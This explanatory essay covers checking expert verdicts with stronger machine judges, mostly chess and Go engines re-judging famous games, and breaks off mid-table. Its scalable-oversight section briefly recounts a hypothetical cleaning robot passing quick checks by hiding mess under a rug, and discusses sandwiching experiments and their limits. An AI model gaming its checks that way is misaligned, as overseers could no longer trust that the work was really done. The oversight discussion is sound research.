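# Checking Expert Judgements When Only an AI Can Judge Better

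## An expert's verdict that only a machine can check

An expert judgement is a skilled person's verdict on a question in their own field, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, a referee's opinion that a proof is sound, or a chess grandmaster's note that a move was a mistake. Experts are sometimes wrong, and people usually find out by asking a better expert. The best chess and Go players have no better human to ask, but programs play both games far more strongly than any person, and players have used them to recheck commentary that earlier generations took as settled. Researchers now use AI systems in a similar way in mathematics, science and medicine. An AI system used this way is a machine judge, and it is hard to know whether its verdict is right when no person can judge as well.

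José Raúl Capablanca, world chess champion from 1921 to 1927, played a game that won high acclaim as a brilliancy. The blog post *Destroying a Forgacs Brilliancy...Technically* (2025) reports that Stockfish, a free chess program, instantly found the refutation (a reply that proves a move or plan unsound), which was a rook move to the square a6. Someone who does not play chess has no way to choose between the two verdicts, because they cannot judge the position themselves, and Capablanca's reputation supports one verdict while the program's strength supports the other.

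In this situation, a layperson wants an answer but cannot work it out. An expert can work something out and explain it, but may be mistaken. A machine judge is stronger than the expert, and its output is a number and some sequences of moves. Faced with that output, the expert can end up about as helpless as the layperson. In *Fischer-Gadia ruined by Stockfish*, a chess writer on the site Lichess checked a favourite teaching example from Bobby Fischer's games and found that Stockfish rated Fischer's moves as inaccurate. The writer at first stood by Fischer, but after going through some variations with the engine's help, concluded "I don't know anymore". Older versions of Stockfish had rated Fischer's moves as good, so the machine's verdict had changed too.

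Asking a better expert never worked perfectly, even when one existed. In *Analytical Disaccord*, the chess historian Edward Winter (1996) collected what leading masters wrote about a single game, Capablanca against Bogoljubow at Moscow in 1925. Both players had analysed it, and so had Lasker, Alekhine and Euwe, each of whom was world champion at some time. Winter found profound disagreement among the analyses. An engine could settle many of those disputes today, but no human is expert enough to settle a dispute with the engine.

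### How an engine reaches its verdict

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and evaluates positions. A modern chess engine searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches.

The search uses a principle called minimax, which Stockfish's official FAQ explains. White wants the score as high as possible and Black wants it as low as possible. The engine tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and keeps the line in which both sides do the best they can. Each move by one player is a ply, and the number of plies searched is the depth. The starting position has 20 moves and later positions usually have many more, so even at millions of positions per second, a full search would get no deeper than about 8 or 10 plies.

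Stockfish searches deeper by skipping most of the tree. It drops unpromising branches (pruning), searches doubtful ones less deeply (reductions) and follows forcing moves such as checks further than the rest (extensions). According to the FAQ, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers about 1.5 moves per ply. That makes 1.5 to the 50th power, or about 640 million positions, while a full search with 30 moves per ply would have to cover a 74-digit number of positions. As a result of these shortcuts, the engine sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

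At the end of each line it searches, Stockfish scores the position with a small neural network called NNUE. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Its training targets are engine scores rather than grandmasters' opinions, so in effect it learns to guess at once what a search would have concluded.

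Of the two components, search is often the easier to check, because it can produce a line of moves that a person can follow. In *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, Taylor Kingston ran an older engine, Rybka 3, over Alexander Alekhine's book on the New York tournament of 1924. In one note Alekhine, who would soon be world champion, recommended a rook move that attacks White's queen. The move loses because White can reply with a knight move that defends the queen and joins it in threatening immediate checkmate. If the rook takes the queen, the knight recaptures with check and also attacks Black's queen. A patient beginner with a board can confirm this. The line is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone weaker than the judge check a verdict.

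A strategic verdict is harder to check this way. In *Re-Engineering the Chess Classics* (2023), Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Steve Giddins used recent engines to re-examine famous games. They write that older engines were superb at tactics but of little use on positional questions, and that this changed with AlphaZero and the self-learning engines that followed. The newer programs give up material for long-term activity without a concrete sequence that wins it back, so there may be no short line to show a doubter, only a higher score. The work at times left Sadler and Giddins "wondering whether we actually understand anything at all about chess", though they were partly joking.

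### What the number means

The score is the engine's numerical estimate of who stands better, called its evaluation. Chess engines traditionally gave it in pawns. In the Rybka figures that Kingston prints, +1.00 means that White is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn, and +5.00 by a rook. Stockfish's developers stopped defining the score this way with version 15.1 in December 2022. In Stockfish, +1.00 now means a 50 percent chance of winning, and 0.00 means that both sides are equally likely to win and almost every game is a draw. In a September 2026 refit of the scale, recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), 98.7 percent of games at 0.00 are draws.

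Those probabilities describe Stockfish playing an equal copy of itself, at a minute per game plus a fraction of a second per move. They do not predict how two people would do from the same position. According to the FAQ, a player can win from a negative evaluation against a weak opponent. Websites, not Stockfish, add labels such as "brilliant" and "blunder", typically when the evaluation jumps or drops. So when people report that an engine called a move a losing mistake, they are interpreting a drop in its evaluation.

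Stockfish's score is an estimate except in some positions with only a few pieces left. Databases called tablebases contain the exact result of every such position, and when Stockfish reaches one that a tablebase lists as won, it reports a score of 200.00. These positions have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of both the expert and the machine judge. Most positions that experts argue about have far too many pieces to be in a tablebase.

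### How large the gap is

Players measure strength by Elo ratings, which predict scores from differences in rating. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, a win counts 1 and a draw counts half. Equal players have a gap of zero and expect 0.5. For a player facing an opponent rated 800 points higher, the exponent is 2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.0099. Over a hundred games that comes to roughly one point, which could be a single win or a pair of draws.

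The developers' own tests fit the formula. When they first compared Stockfish with and without the NNUE network, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 in one run of 60,000. It scored 63 percent of the points, which the formula converts to a gap of about 93 Elo, the same gap the developers reported.

Stockfish has been rated above 4000 on some lists. The formula can't be applied to the difference between that rating and the best human's, because ratings from separate pools of opponents have no common reference point. According to the FAQ, it is almost impossible to rate the engine on a human scale, because a human would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. Even a very high rating only summarises whole games and does not establish that the engine is right about a particular position.

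### Scalable oversight

AI researchers call the general form of this problem scalable oversight. The term first referred to a shortage of time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to reward it by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. The problem is how to make good use of limited careful human evaluation. One of their suggestions is to reveal the true reward on only a fraction of training runs, say a random 10 percent, and have the robot learn which quick checks predict it. They assume that the careful evaluation, though slow, is available and correct.

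Six years later the emphasis had moved. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Extra time may not help here, since an admirer of Capablanca could study his game for a month and still miss the rook move. This definition fits the chess example and is the one in common use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends it to machine supervisors, such as smaller models that are weaker but more trustworthy. Practice is well behind the theory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

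Why the machine is better also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard theoretical picture as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. Most of that theory attributes the AI's advantage to computing power, but Lechner and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the AI has learned things about the world that people have not. A chess engine has both advantages, computing power in its search and learned knowledge in its trained network, and the search more readily produces something a person can check.

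### Sandwiching, and where it stops working

Bowman and colleagues wanted to experiment on oversight before AI systems overtook human experts, so they adopted sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than laypeople but less reliable than experts. The laypeople then try to get dependable answers from the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Once the laypeople are satisfied, experts check the result. For example, a group of non-clinicians might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

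Their own trial was simpler. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, either on specialised exam subjects or on a long story they had only five minutes to read. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts. With the chatbot's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Only five people did each task, and the results cover four of them. The researchers left out one person per task who had outscored the model unaided (84 percent on one task and 89 on the other), because the design assumes that participants score lower than the model on their own.

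The design makes the same kind of assumption about the experts, whose evaluation Bowman and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. Suppose instead that the experts are right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the machine on 98, and that the machine's two errors fall on questions the experts got right. The two then disagree on 12 questions, and the machine scores 88 against the experts' answers. A worse machine that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100. If a layperson sides with the machine on one of the disputed questions, the experts cannot tell whether the oversight worked or the machine misled the layperson.

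Sandwiching was always meant as practice for situations where no expert exists. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the hope that techniques which succeed where experts can check them will also succeed there. That may be true, but a sandwiching experiment cannot test it.

### Judging the machine and correcting the expert

In most work on scalable oversight, a person judges an AI system's output, such as whether an answer is correct or code is safe, and the worry is that the person will miss the AI's error. But when Stockfish overturns a note by Alekhine, an AI system is correcting a person. The worry then is that people will keep the expert's error or replace it with a new one made by the AI.

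Outside games, developers commonly train AI judges on expert labels, then test how often the judges agree with other expert labels. A judge trained this way can learn the experts' mistakes, and it will lose marks on the test wherever it avoids them. A few wrong verdicts may also cause many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues studied a learner that never sees the right answers, only a human's verdicts on arguments about them. They proved that in some cases, if a learner would make at most *d* mistakes under a flawless human judge, then *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*.

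Some developers have replaced part of the human labelling with AI labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a model to be less harmful using another model's feedback in place of human labels for harmfulness. They warned that this could further automate decisions and quite possibly obscure them. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes test sets annotated by language models instead of people. AI labelling replaces the experts' errors with the labelling model's errors, so someone still has to justify trusting the labelling model.

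There are four possible grounds for believing a machine judge. The first is outcomes, where people act on the verdict and see what happens, as when two engines play out a disputed position many times. The second is a certificate that people can check themselves, like the knight move that refutes Alekhine's recommendation. The third is opposing argument, in which a second system of similar strength attacks the verdict in front of a weaker judge, as in the procedure called debate. The fourth is track record, the judge's past success on questions that people later answered by other means. Deference means accepting a verdict without being able to assess the reasons for it, and the case for it depends on how far outcomes and track record alone can justify believing the judge.

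## How chess engines corrected the notes to famous games

The notes to a famous game make definite claims, for example that one move lost the game and another would have saved it. When a stronger engine appears, an analyst can check each claim. The analyst sets up the position the note discusses, sees which move the engine chooses, and has engines play the position out against each other to find out who wins. If other engines give the same result, the analyst rewrites the note in words, since a reader learns little from a bare score.

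One engine's score is weak evidence by itself. The computer scientists Guid and Bratko collected scores from ten programs, all searching to the same depth, for a position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca (*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*). The scores ranged from +0.20 to −0.35, so they differed even on which player stood better. Two versions of one program, Shredder, gave −0.35 and 0.00.

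Sadler and Giddins relied heavily on games between engines, mostly Stockfish against a rival called Dragon, and they print games with each engine playing each side. If only Stockfish wins with White, White's position may be winning or Stockfish may be the stronger player. If both engines win with White, the position is the more likely explanation.

### Botvinnik against Tal, 1960

Mikhail Botvinnik defended his world title against Mikhail Tal in Moscow in 1960. In the sixth game, Tal, playing Black, put a knight where a pawn could take it and went on to win. Analysts have struggled with the position ever since.

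Chess notation names a square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8, counted from White's side). A capital letter stands for the piece that moves (N is a knight), and a move without one is a pawn move. An x means a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black. Tal's sacrifice was 21...Nf4, a knight to f4 on Black's 21st move. Botvinnik took the knight with a pawn, and Tal took that pawn with one of his own. That left the following position, with White to move. Capitals are White's pieces and small letters Black's.

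```
8  .  .  r  .  .  .  k  .
7  p  p  .  .  .  .  b  p
6  .  .  .  p  .  .  p  .
5  .  .  .  P  .  b  .  .
4  .  q  r  .  .  p  .  .
3  .  .  N  .  B  .  .  P
2  P  P  .  .  Q  P  B  K
1  R  .  R  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Tal has given up a knight, normally worth about three pawns, for one pawn. His pawn on f4 attacks the bishop on e3, so Botvinnik has to respond. The bishop can't safely take the pawn on a7 at once, because Tal's queen would go to a5 and attack it, and it would have no safe square. Botvinnik retreats with 23.Bd2, which puts the bishop between his queen and the pawn on b2. The queen no longer guards that pawn, so Tal can take it.

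Grisha Goldberg, Botvinnik's assistant for the match, said that White could have won with 23.a3, a pawn move that attacks Black's queen. If the queen goes to a5, it no longer attacks b2, so the bishop can safely retreat to d2. If the queen goes to b3, it can no longer reach a5, so White can play 24.Bxa7 and keep an extra piece. The engines that Sadler and Giddins used also found that 23.a3 wins.

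Goldberg's supporting analysis, however, contains a mistake. Tal said he would have answered 24.Bxa7 with 24...Be5, which lines up his bishop with White's king on h2, with only Black's own pawn on f4 between them. If the pawn advances to f3, it attacks White's queen and uncovers check from the bishop. Goldberg's case rested on 25.Bf3, which blocks the pawn with White's other bishop. All the analysts, including Tal, considered only the reply 25...b6, which shuts in the bishop on a7. The engine found 25...Ra8, which attacks that bishop. Black can capture it wherever it moves, and is then clearly better.

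White wins only with 25.f3. The move blocks Black's pawn and, by vacating f2, opens squares for the distant bishop to return to. Black shuts the bishop in with 25...b6. Tal had analysed this far and continued with a queen move that leads to a drawn ending. The engine's move was 26.a4. The pawn can then advance to a5 and attack the pawn that blocks the bishop. It also guards b5, where White may want to put the queen or knight, and clears a3 for a rook. Stockfish won a 63-move game against Dragon from here, and its bishop escaped through b8, c7 and d8.

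So Goldberg was right that 23.a3 wins, but his proof was flawed. Anyone who had found 25...Ra8 in 1960 would have had good reason to reject the proof, and might easily have concluded, wrongly, that Tal's sacrifice was sound. People can check the refutation of Goldberg's line in a minute because it is one move long. The claim that 26.a4 wins is harder to check because it rests on engine analysis and on a game that lasted another 37 moves.

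Human analysts got a good deal right. After Botvinnik's 23.Bd2, Tal could have drawn with 23...Be5. He wrote that move down, then changed his mind and took the pawn on b2 with his queen, which should have lost. During the game, both players looked at a line in which White seemed to have nothing better than repeating moves. Botvinnik avoided it, chose something worse and lost. A few days later, Salo Flohr found that White wins in that line with 27.Be4. The bishop attacks Black's queen, and White wins whether or not a rook takes the bishop. The engines confirmed Flohr's move and found a second win.

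Tal also judged his own play well. He said there was no point arguing over whether the sacrifice was sound, because his other options at that stage were bad. If the sacrifice failed, he said, the real mistake was his 17th move, rook to c4. Engine analysis supports him. The engines rated a knight retreat slightly above the sacrifice, but White won most of the engine games that followed the retreat. The rook on c4 had taken away one of his queen's escape squares and needed the queen to defend it. If Botvinnik had pushed his pawn to a3 on move 18 or 19, he could have driven the queen to b3 and then trapped it by bringing a bishop to d1.

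### From tactical errors to strategic ones

An earlier round of corrections began with *My Great Predecessors*, Garry Kasparov's history of the world champions told through annotated games. The first volume appeared in 2003. Kasparov had checked the games with an older type of engine, which was strong mainly at tactics.

Kasparov invited readers, including amateurs, to send in corrections, and he published some of his own. In *Garry Kasparov's Great Predecessors*, Kasparov (2003) returned to a game that Adolf Anderssen won in 1852. He concluded that a bishop move recommended by Lasker was somewhat stronger than the rook move that set up Anderssen's famous finish. He also quoted the grandmaster Igor Zaitsev, who thought mistakes were inevitable and excusable in such a wide-ranging work.

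Sergey Sorokhtin, a construction manager from St Petersburg with no chess title, was the keenest of the correctors. He used Fritz, a commercial engine. *Sorokhtin takes on Kasparov* (Müller and Friedel, 2004) presents six of his findings. One concerns a 1922 game that Kasparov thought Treybal could have saved against Alekhine by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that draws the game. Sorokhtin noticed that at the end of Kasparov's line Black can block the check with his queen and then win. Another concerns the 1925 game between Capablanca and Bogoljubow, about which Winter found so many masters disagreeing. The Soviet master Panov had claimed that a queen move would have won for Capablanca, and Kasparov had denied it. Sorokhtin showed that Panov was right.

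Karsten Müller, a grandmaster, checked all six and sided with Sorokhtin each time, although in one case he said only that he could not find an advantage for White. Sorokhtin could correct the strongest player in the world because his corrections were lines of moves, which Müller could check without taking anyone's word for them. Sorokhtin did not rely on the engine alone. He said that an analyst has to recognise the critical positions and have a feeling for the promising lines, "even if Fritz is mistaken about them".

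People also found errors in masters' notes without engines, but slowly. Gserper, in *How To Learn From Chess Masters' Mistakes*, recalls that Kasparov once assigned him to find the mistakes in Kasparov's own notes to a single game. Finding eight major ones took almost a month and about 50 pages of analysis. Gserper estimates that practically every other game Alekhine annotated contains at least one clear mistake. Most modern authors check their work by computer, and errors in their notes are now very hard to find.

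The neural engines that arrived after 2018 led to a different kind of correction. In Paris in 1933, Alekhine, playing Black, beat Eugene Znosko-Borovsky, and later said he had formed a six-point plan that led by force to a winning position. Sadler and Giddins had engines play on from the position he reached on completing the plan. When White just waited, every game ended in a draw. Znosko-Borovsky lost because he then made a bad pawn move. Alekhine had carried out his plan well, but he was wrong that it forced a win. Many players have shared his belief that a great technician's small advantage more or less wins by itself.

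The evidence against Alekhine is a set of drawn games between engines, which persuades only someone who trusts that the engines found the best moves for both sides. In another case, Viktor Korchnoi suggested an improvement for his opponent in a 1997 game, and the engines rated White's position as much better after it.

### Scoring whole careers

Researchers have also used engines to judge thousands of moves at once. The usual measure is average loss:

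average loss = (1/n) × the sum of (evaluation of best move − evaluation of move played)

Here n is the number of moves, and both evaluations are from the point of view of the player making the move. If a player makes four moves and loses 0, 0.30, 0 and 0.10 pawns compared with the engine's choices, the average loss is 0.10. Lower is better, and zero means the engine rated none of its own choices above the moves played.

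Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, applied this method to the fourteen classical world champions up to 2006. They used an engine called Crafty, searching 12 plies deep, on more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 title match games. They began at the 12th move, partly because later champions knew much more about openings. They also dropped moves when both the move played and the engine's choice scored more than two pawns from equality, because a player who is winning easily may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one, and a losing player may gamble.

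Capablanca came first with an average loss of 0.1008 pawns per move, just ahead of Vladimir Kramnik at 0.1058. Karpov and Kasparov followed at 0.1275 and 0.1292. Tal was eleventh, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, came last with 0.2300. Capablanca also had the simplest positions. To measure complexity, Guid and Bratko added up the difference in evaluation between the best and second-best moves each time Crafty's top move changed as it searched deeper. When they estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

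Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that Crafty was weaker than many of the players it ranked. By this method Crafty would come top of any list, and stronger engines would rank lower the less they played like it. So the study had measured which champion played most like Crafty. In one of Riis's examples, Crafty counted Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Larsen as a mistake of 0.41 pawns, though it was the only move that led to a clear win. In another, Crafty counted Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short as a mistake of more than two pawns, and did not have the move among its top twenty choices.

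Guid and Bratko answered the same complaint from other readers with a small calculation. Let p be the chance that a player finds the best move, q the chance that the engine does, and m the number of inferior moves, each equally likely when someone errs. The engine credits the player with the best move if both find it or if both make the same mistake, so

credited share = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / m

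Suppose the engine finds the best move 70 percent of the time and there are ten inferior moves. Players who find the best move 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time then get credit for 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 percent. All three figures are too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is as strong as the engine gets no advantage.

The calculation assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players' mistakes, which Riis in effect denied. A player who found the best move only 70 percent of the time, but always chose the same move as the engine, would score 100 percent. Whether a weak judge can rank stronger players therefore depends on how much it shares the mistakes of some of them, and only a test with other engines can show that.

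Guid and Bratko later ran such tests with three stronger programs. Capablanca still came out ahead of Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, with every program and at every depth. This is good evidence that the large gaps in the ranking did not come from Crafty's style. Smaller differences were less stable. Rybka 3 reversed Crafty's order by putting Kasparov ahead of Karpov, and it rated Fischer significantly better than Crafty had, which supports part of what Riis said about Fischer. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* adds that quiet players tend to score better than tacticians who steer for positions that are difficult for both sides, a reservation that applies to any engine. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, describes a much larger project by Jean-Marc Alliot, which covered more than two million positions and forecast the results of imaginary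 matches, such as Magnus Carlsen beating Vasily Smyslov 57 to 43.

### Regan's model of human choice

The best move is much easier to find when the alternatives are terrible, but average loss does not account for this. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) criticised the earlier study for considering only the move played and the move the engine ranked best. They had Rybka 3 evaluate nearly all the legal moves in each position and asked how likely a player of a given strength was to choose each one.

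Let d be how much worse a move is than the best one, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is already far ahead. The model gives each move a weight

y = exp(−(d/s)^c)

and sets its probability to the best move's probability raised to the power 1/y, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The two numbers s and c describe the player. A small s means that the player can tell slightly inferior moves from the best one, and a large c means that the player rarely makes a really bad move. Regan and Haworth fitted both numbers to games between players of known rating.

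When a player has only two moves to choose from and their scaled evaluations differ by 0.10, the values fitted for 2006 to 2009 give a player rated 2700 about a 69 percent chance of picking the better move, and a player rated 1600 about a 64 percent chance. When the difference is 1.00, the chances are about 93 and 82 percent. The model therefore separates strong players from weak ones mainly by how often they make large mistakes.

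Running the model backwards turns a set of moves into a rating. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fits s and c to a player's games, uses them to predict the player's average error on a fixed set of positions, and converts the result:

rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

An average error of 0.0572 corresponds to a rating of about 2690, and 0.0883 to about 2210. The relation between errors and ratings stayed much the same from the late 1970s to the late 2000s, so Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation in chess ratings. They estimated that their judge, Rybka 3, had a rating between 2650 and 2700 at the depth they used. That was about the level of the best players in their data, so the judge was still not clearly stronger than everyone it measured.

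For the 1960 match, Regan's method rates Botvinnik's play at 2690 and Tal's at 2683, although Tal won the title. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 150 points either way, because the method counts only about 700 moves per player. Tal may have played better than his rating suggests. He may also have gained from making Botvinnik's decisions difficult, which is not reflected in a rating based on his own errors.

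Regan took up the subject because of an accusation of cheating at the 2006 world championship, as he recounts in *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026), and he now uses the method to assess such accusations. Anbarci and Ismail, in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, propose breaking ties by the quality of each player's moves, as measured by Stockfish 16. They total the value a player's moves lose instead of averaging it, because a player can lower an average by dragging out a drawn game. Someone who has lost 8 pawns' worth of value over 40 moves averages 0.20 per move, and 40 more moves without error in a dead position would halve that. Their rule would have given the tied 2018 championship match to Carlsen, whose total loss was 27.5 pawns to Fabiano Caruana's 27.8. That margin of 0.3 pawns over twelve games is smaller than the difference between the scores two versions of Shredder gave one position.

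### How good a move is and how hard it was to find

Riis made another objection, which would apply even to a stronger engine. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In a drawn position, all the moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent, but some are better against a human because they are harder to answer. Which moves are harder depends partly on the opponent.

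The programmer Bram Cohen argues in *Automated Chess Commentary's Sorry State And Possible Improvements* that notes based on perfect play would often pick out the wrong moment. A position can remain a theoretical draw long after a human has any realistic chance of holding it, so the notes would mark the losing mistake at some dull later move that missed an obscure defence. Cohen thinks Stockfish's verdicts have some of the same fault, since they describe the prospects of a player rated about 3000 against an equal. He proposes training a program on human games to predict the result from the position, the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks.

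Notes to old games usually mix the two kinds of claim. In 1858 Paul Morphy gave up a rook against Henry Bird and won brilliantly. Several authors wrote that Bird could have drawn, and Kasparov preferred a simpler move for Morphy. Müller once thought he had proved that the sacrifice wins, but he withdrew the proof in the comments on *Analysing with Garry Kasparov* (Friedel, 2020). He now thinks a computer defending White would hold the draw, though he says he cannot prove that either. He also thinks Morphy would have kept excellent practical winning chances, because people find it much easier to play Black's queen than to coordinate White's many pieces. An engine's evaluation helps show whether the sacrifice wins against best play, but it does not settle whether playing it against Bird was a good choice.

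Some researchers have tried to measure difficulty separately. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measures how many reasonable alternatives there are along the engine's main line. A line of mostly forced moves is easy to follow, but when there are many plausible choices, everyone except experts struggles, especially in positions within one pawn of equality, which make up about two thirds of the total. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that some positions an engine scores as equal consistently produce lopsided results between people. It also describes earlier work that used endgame tablebases to establish the right moves and found that a position's difficulty explained more of human error than the player's skill or the time available.

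Levin's *Grandmaster Vs. Game Review* (2026) shows how a grandmaster and an engine contribute differently to commentary. Levin asked the grandmaster Rafael Leitao to annotate, without an engine, a 1946 game he had never seen, in which Gusev gave up his queen against Auerbach and won slowly. Levin then compared Leitao's notes with those of Game Review, the automatic commentary on Chess.com.

Game Review was much better at finding chances for the defender. Leitao seemed to approve of the pawn advance that began White's attack, and he passed over a natural knight move two turns later. According to Game Review, Black could have been better after either move. But it also labelled White's 23rd move a mistake because another move was stronger, although White was still winning. That move prepared the queen sacrifice people remember the game for. The program's summary was "That free piece won White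 a hard-fought game." Leitao explained that the sacrifice worked because Black's pieces had to keep preventing checkmate on f8, so Black could not use his far greater material.

Even after the sacrifice, Black had one way to save himself, starting with a pawn capture on move 29. Game Review found the capture but illustrated it with a line that omits White's most testing reply. Leitao examined that reply but judged the position lost for Black because he missed one queen move, 32...Qa3. From a3 the queen guards against the checkmate, helps to hold back White's pawn and threatens perpetual check. Levin expects that strong human players would still usually win the position with White.

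## How programs re-judged old Go games and problems

Many corrections to chess annotations include a sequence of moves that anyone can play through. A Go program's correction is more often an estimate that a famous move was worth two or three points less than another, and there is usually no short sequence that proves it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more empty space than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty crossing next to it. Each surrounded crossing counts as a point, and Japanese rules also give a point for each captured stone. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in modern games White receives extra points called komi, often 6.5 or 7.5. Nineteenth-century players used no komi.

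A move in the middle of the board may not surround anything for another hundred moves. A solid group with no weaknesses, which players call thick, earns points later, when its owner attacks nearby stones or can skip a defensive move. Experts judge the value of thickness largely by feel. A program estimates it with a neural network and a search, and reports a chance of winning or an expected margin in points. Someone who doubts the estimate can play the game out from that position, but different continuations may end in different margins.

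### The ear-reddening move

In September 1846 Kuwahara Shusaku, aged 17, played Black in Osaka against Gennan Inseki, a much higher-ranked master. According to John Power's *Invincible*, a collection of Shusaku's games, Gennan's pupils were following the game in another room, and none of the professionals doubted that Gennan was winning. A doctor who knew little about Go disagreed, because he had seen Gennan's ears turn red when Shusaku played move 127 and thought the move had upset him. Shusaku won by two points.

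Power's book, which relies mainly on commentary by the professional Miyamoto Naoki, calls move 127 "a move of genius". Played near the centre of the board, it answered White's attack, helped four weak black stones, enlarged Black's prospects at the top and reduced White's on two sides. Another professional, Kitani Minoru, examined three alternatives and thought White would be satisfied with the result of each.

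AI Sensei, a website that reviews games with the program KataGo, reports that move 127 lost 2.6 points. As in the chess studies, the engine compared the move played with the move it rated best, here in expected points. The loss is larger than Shusaku's winning margin, but it does not show that 127 was worse than every move Kitani rejected.

Other engines also preferred different moves but were less severe. In *AI verdict on Shusaku* (2019), John Fairbairn, who writes about the history of Go, summarised a review by the professional Ohashi Hirofumi using the Chinese program Golaxy. Golaxy could handle a game without komi, and before move 126 it estimated that White would win by three or four points. It rated White's 126 as a wasted move and did not include 127 among its candidate replies, though Fairbairn describes 127 as "not actually bad". In the same discussion, Bill Spight reported that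 Facebook's program ELF gave Black a 4 percent chance both before move 126 and after 127. By ELF's figures, Gennan made a mistake and Shusaku failed to take advantage of it. If KataGo's evaluations followed the same course, the 2.6 points were mostly a missed opportunity, and Shusaku was no worse off than before move 126.

The engines' analyses conflict more clearly with the story of the game than with the praise for move 127. Power concedes that the move did not put Black ahead at once, but calls it the turning point. Golaxy's analysis places the big changes at White's moves 142 and 190, each played just after a break. Power says that Shusaku's play was flawless after an early mistake at move 25, but Golaxy found several more errors. Power also calls Black's lead at move 205 "small but irreversible", while Golaxy forecast a draw at move 213.

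The engines' evaluations match some of the old commentary, including human analysts' judgement that move 25 was a mistake. Golaxy rated Black's move 143 highly, as professionals had, but Leela Zero, the program Fairbairn ran himself, did not. Golaxy also had a known fault, which its developers confirmed to Ohashi. When comfortably ahead, it played to settle the game at once and sometimes got into trouble. No evaluation can explain why Gennan's ears went red. Fairbairn suggests that he was annoyed with himself over move 126 or had been drinking.

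### When two engines disagree

Two engines disagreed widely about a professional game that Otake played in 1971. At move 181, KataGo gave Black a 61 percent chance of winning, while ELF gave Black 24.5 percent. In *Reviewing a 1971 Otake game with Kata* (2020), a player called xela traced much of the gap to komi. ELF always used a komi of 7.5, but the komi in this game was 5 points with White winning ties, which is equivalent to 5.5. KataGo accepts any komi, and the game file had set it to 5. When xela corrected the setting to 5.5, KataGo's estimate of Black's chance of winning dropped from 61 to 47 percent.

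So half a point of komi accounted for 14 of the 36.5 percentage points between the engines. The two extra points that ELF gave White could plausibly account for most of the other 22.5, because the game was so close. Spight says ELF's estimates also tend to be more extreme than those of other programs, so komi may not explain the whole gap. Running KataGo with a komi of 7.5 would show how much of the gap remains. Until someone does that, it would be a mistake to treat the two figures as conflicting answers to the same question.

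In the same game, KataGo's search overlooked White's move 98, and ELF missed it too. When xela put the move on the board, KataGo rated it 11 percentage points better than its own first choice. xela concluded that KataGo's evaluations of nearby moves were unreliable, including its rating of White's move 94 as a blunder. Spight replied that move 94 lost 36 percentage points by ELF's estimate, so it would still be a blunder after subtracting 13 for the oversight.

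Players have also compared professional notes on Shusaku's castle games, official games played before the shogun, with KataGo's analysis. In *Thoughts on Honinbo Shusaku*, a player called Knotwilg found that the two often agreed. Miyamoto had written of one game that the loser made no mistakes and that Shusaku moved ahead imperceptibly. KataGo found no large mistakes either, and its expected margin never swung by more than two or three points. But it found two chances for the loser to fight back, including a cut dismissed in the book.

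In another game, a commentator called the result settled when KataGo still rated the position very close. Fairbairn defended the commentator. He wrote that professionals often say a player one point ahead "cannot lose", meaning that a fellow professional has nowhere left on the board to go wrong. A one-point lead on KataGo's scale can be safe or precarious, depending on how complicated the rest of the game is. Knotwilg replied that Black still had room for error in this game, so the commentator had declared it over slightly too soon.

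An engine can even give two answers about which move is better. In the eighth castle game, White was well behind at move 110. xela ran KataGo on the move White played and on three alternatives:

| White's move | Expected margin for Black | Black's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Played in the game | 9.3 points | 95.4% |
| First alternative | 13.6 points | 90.3% |
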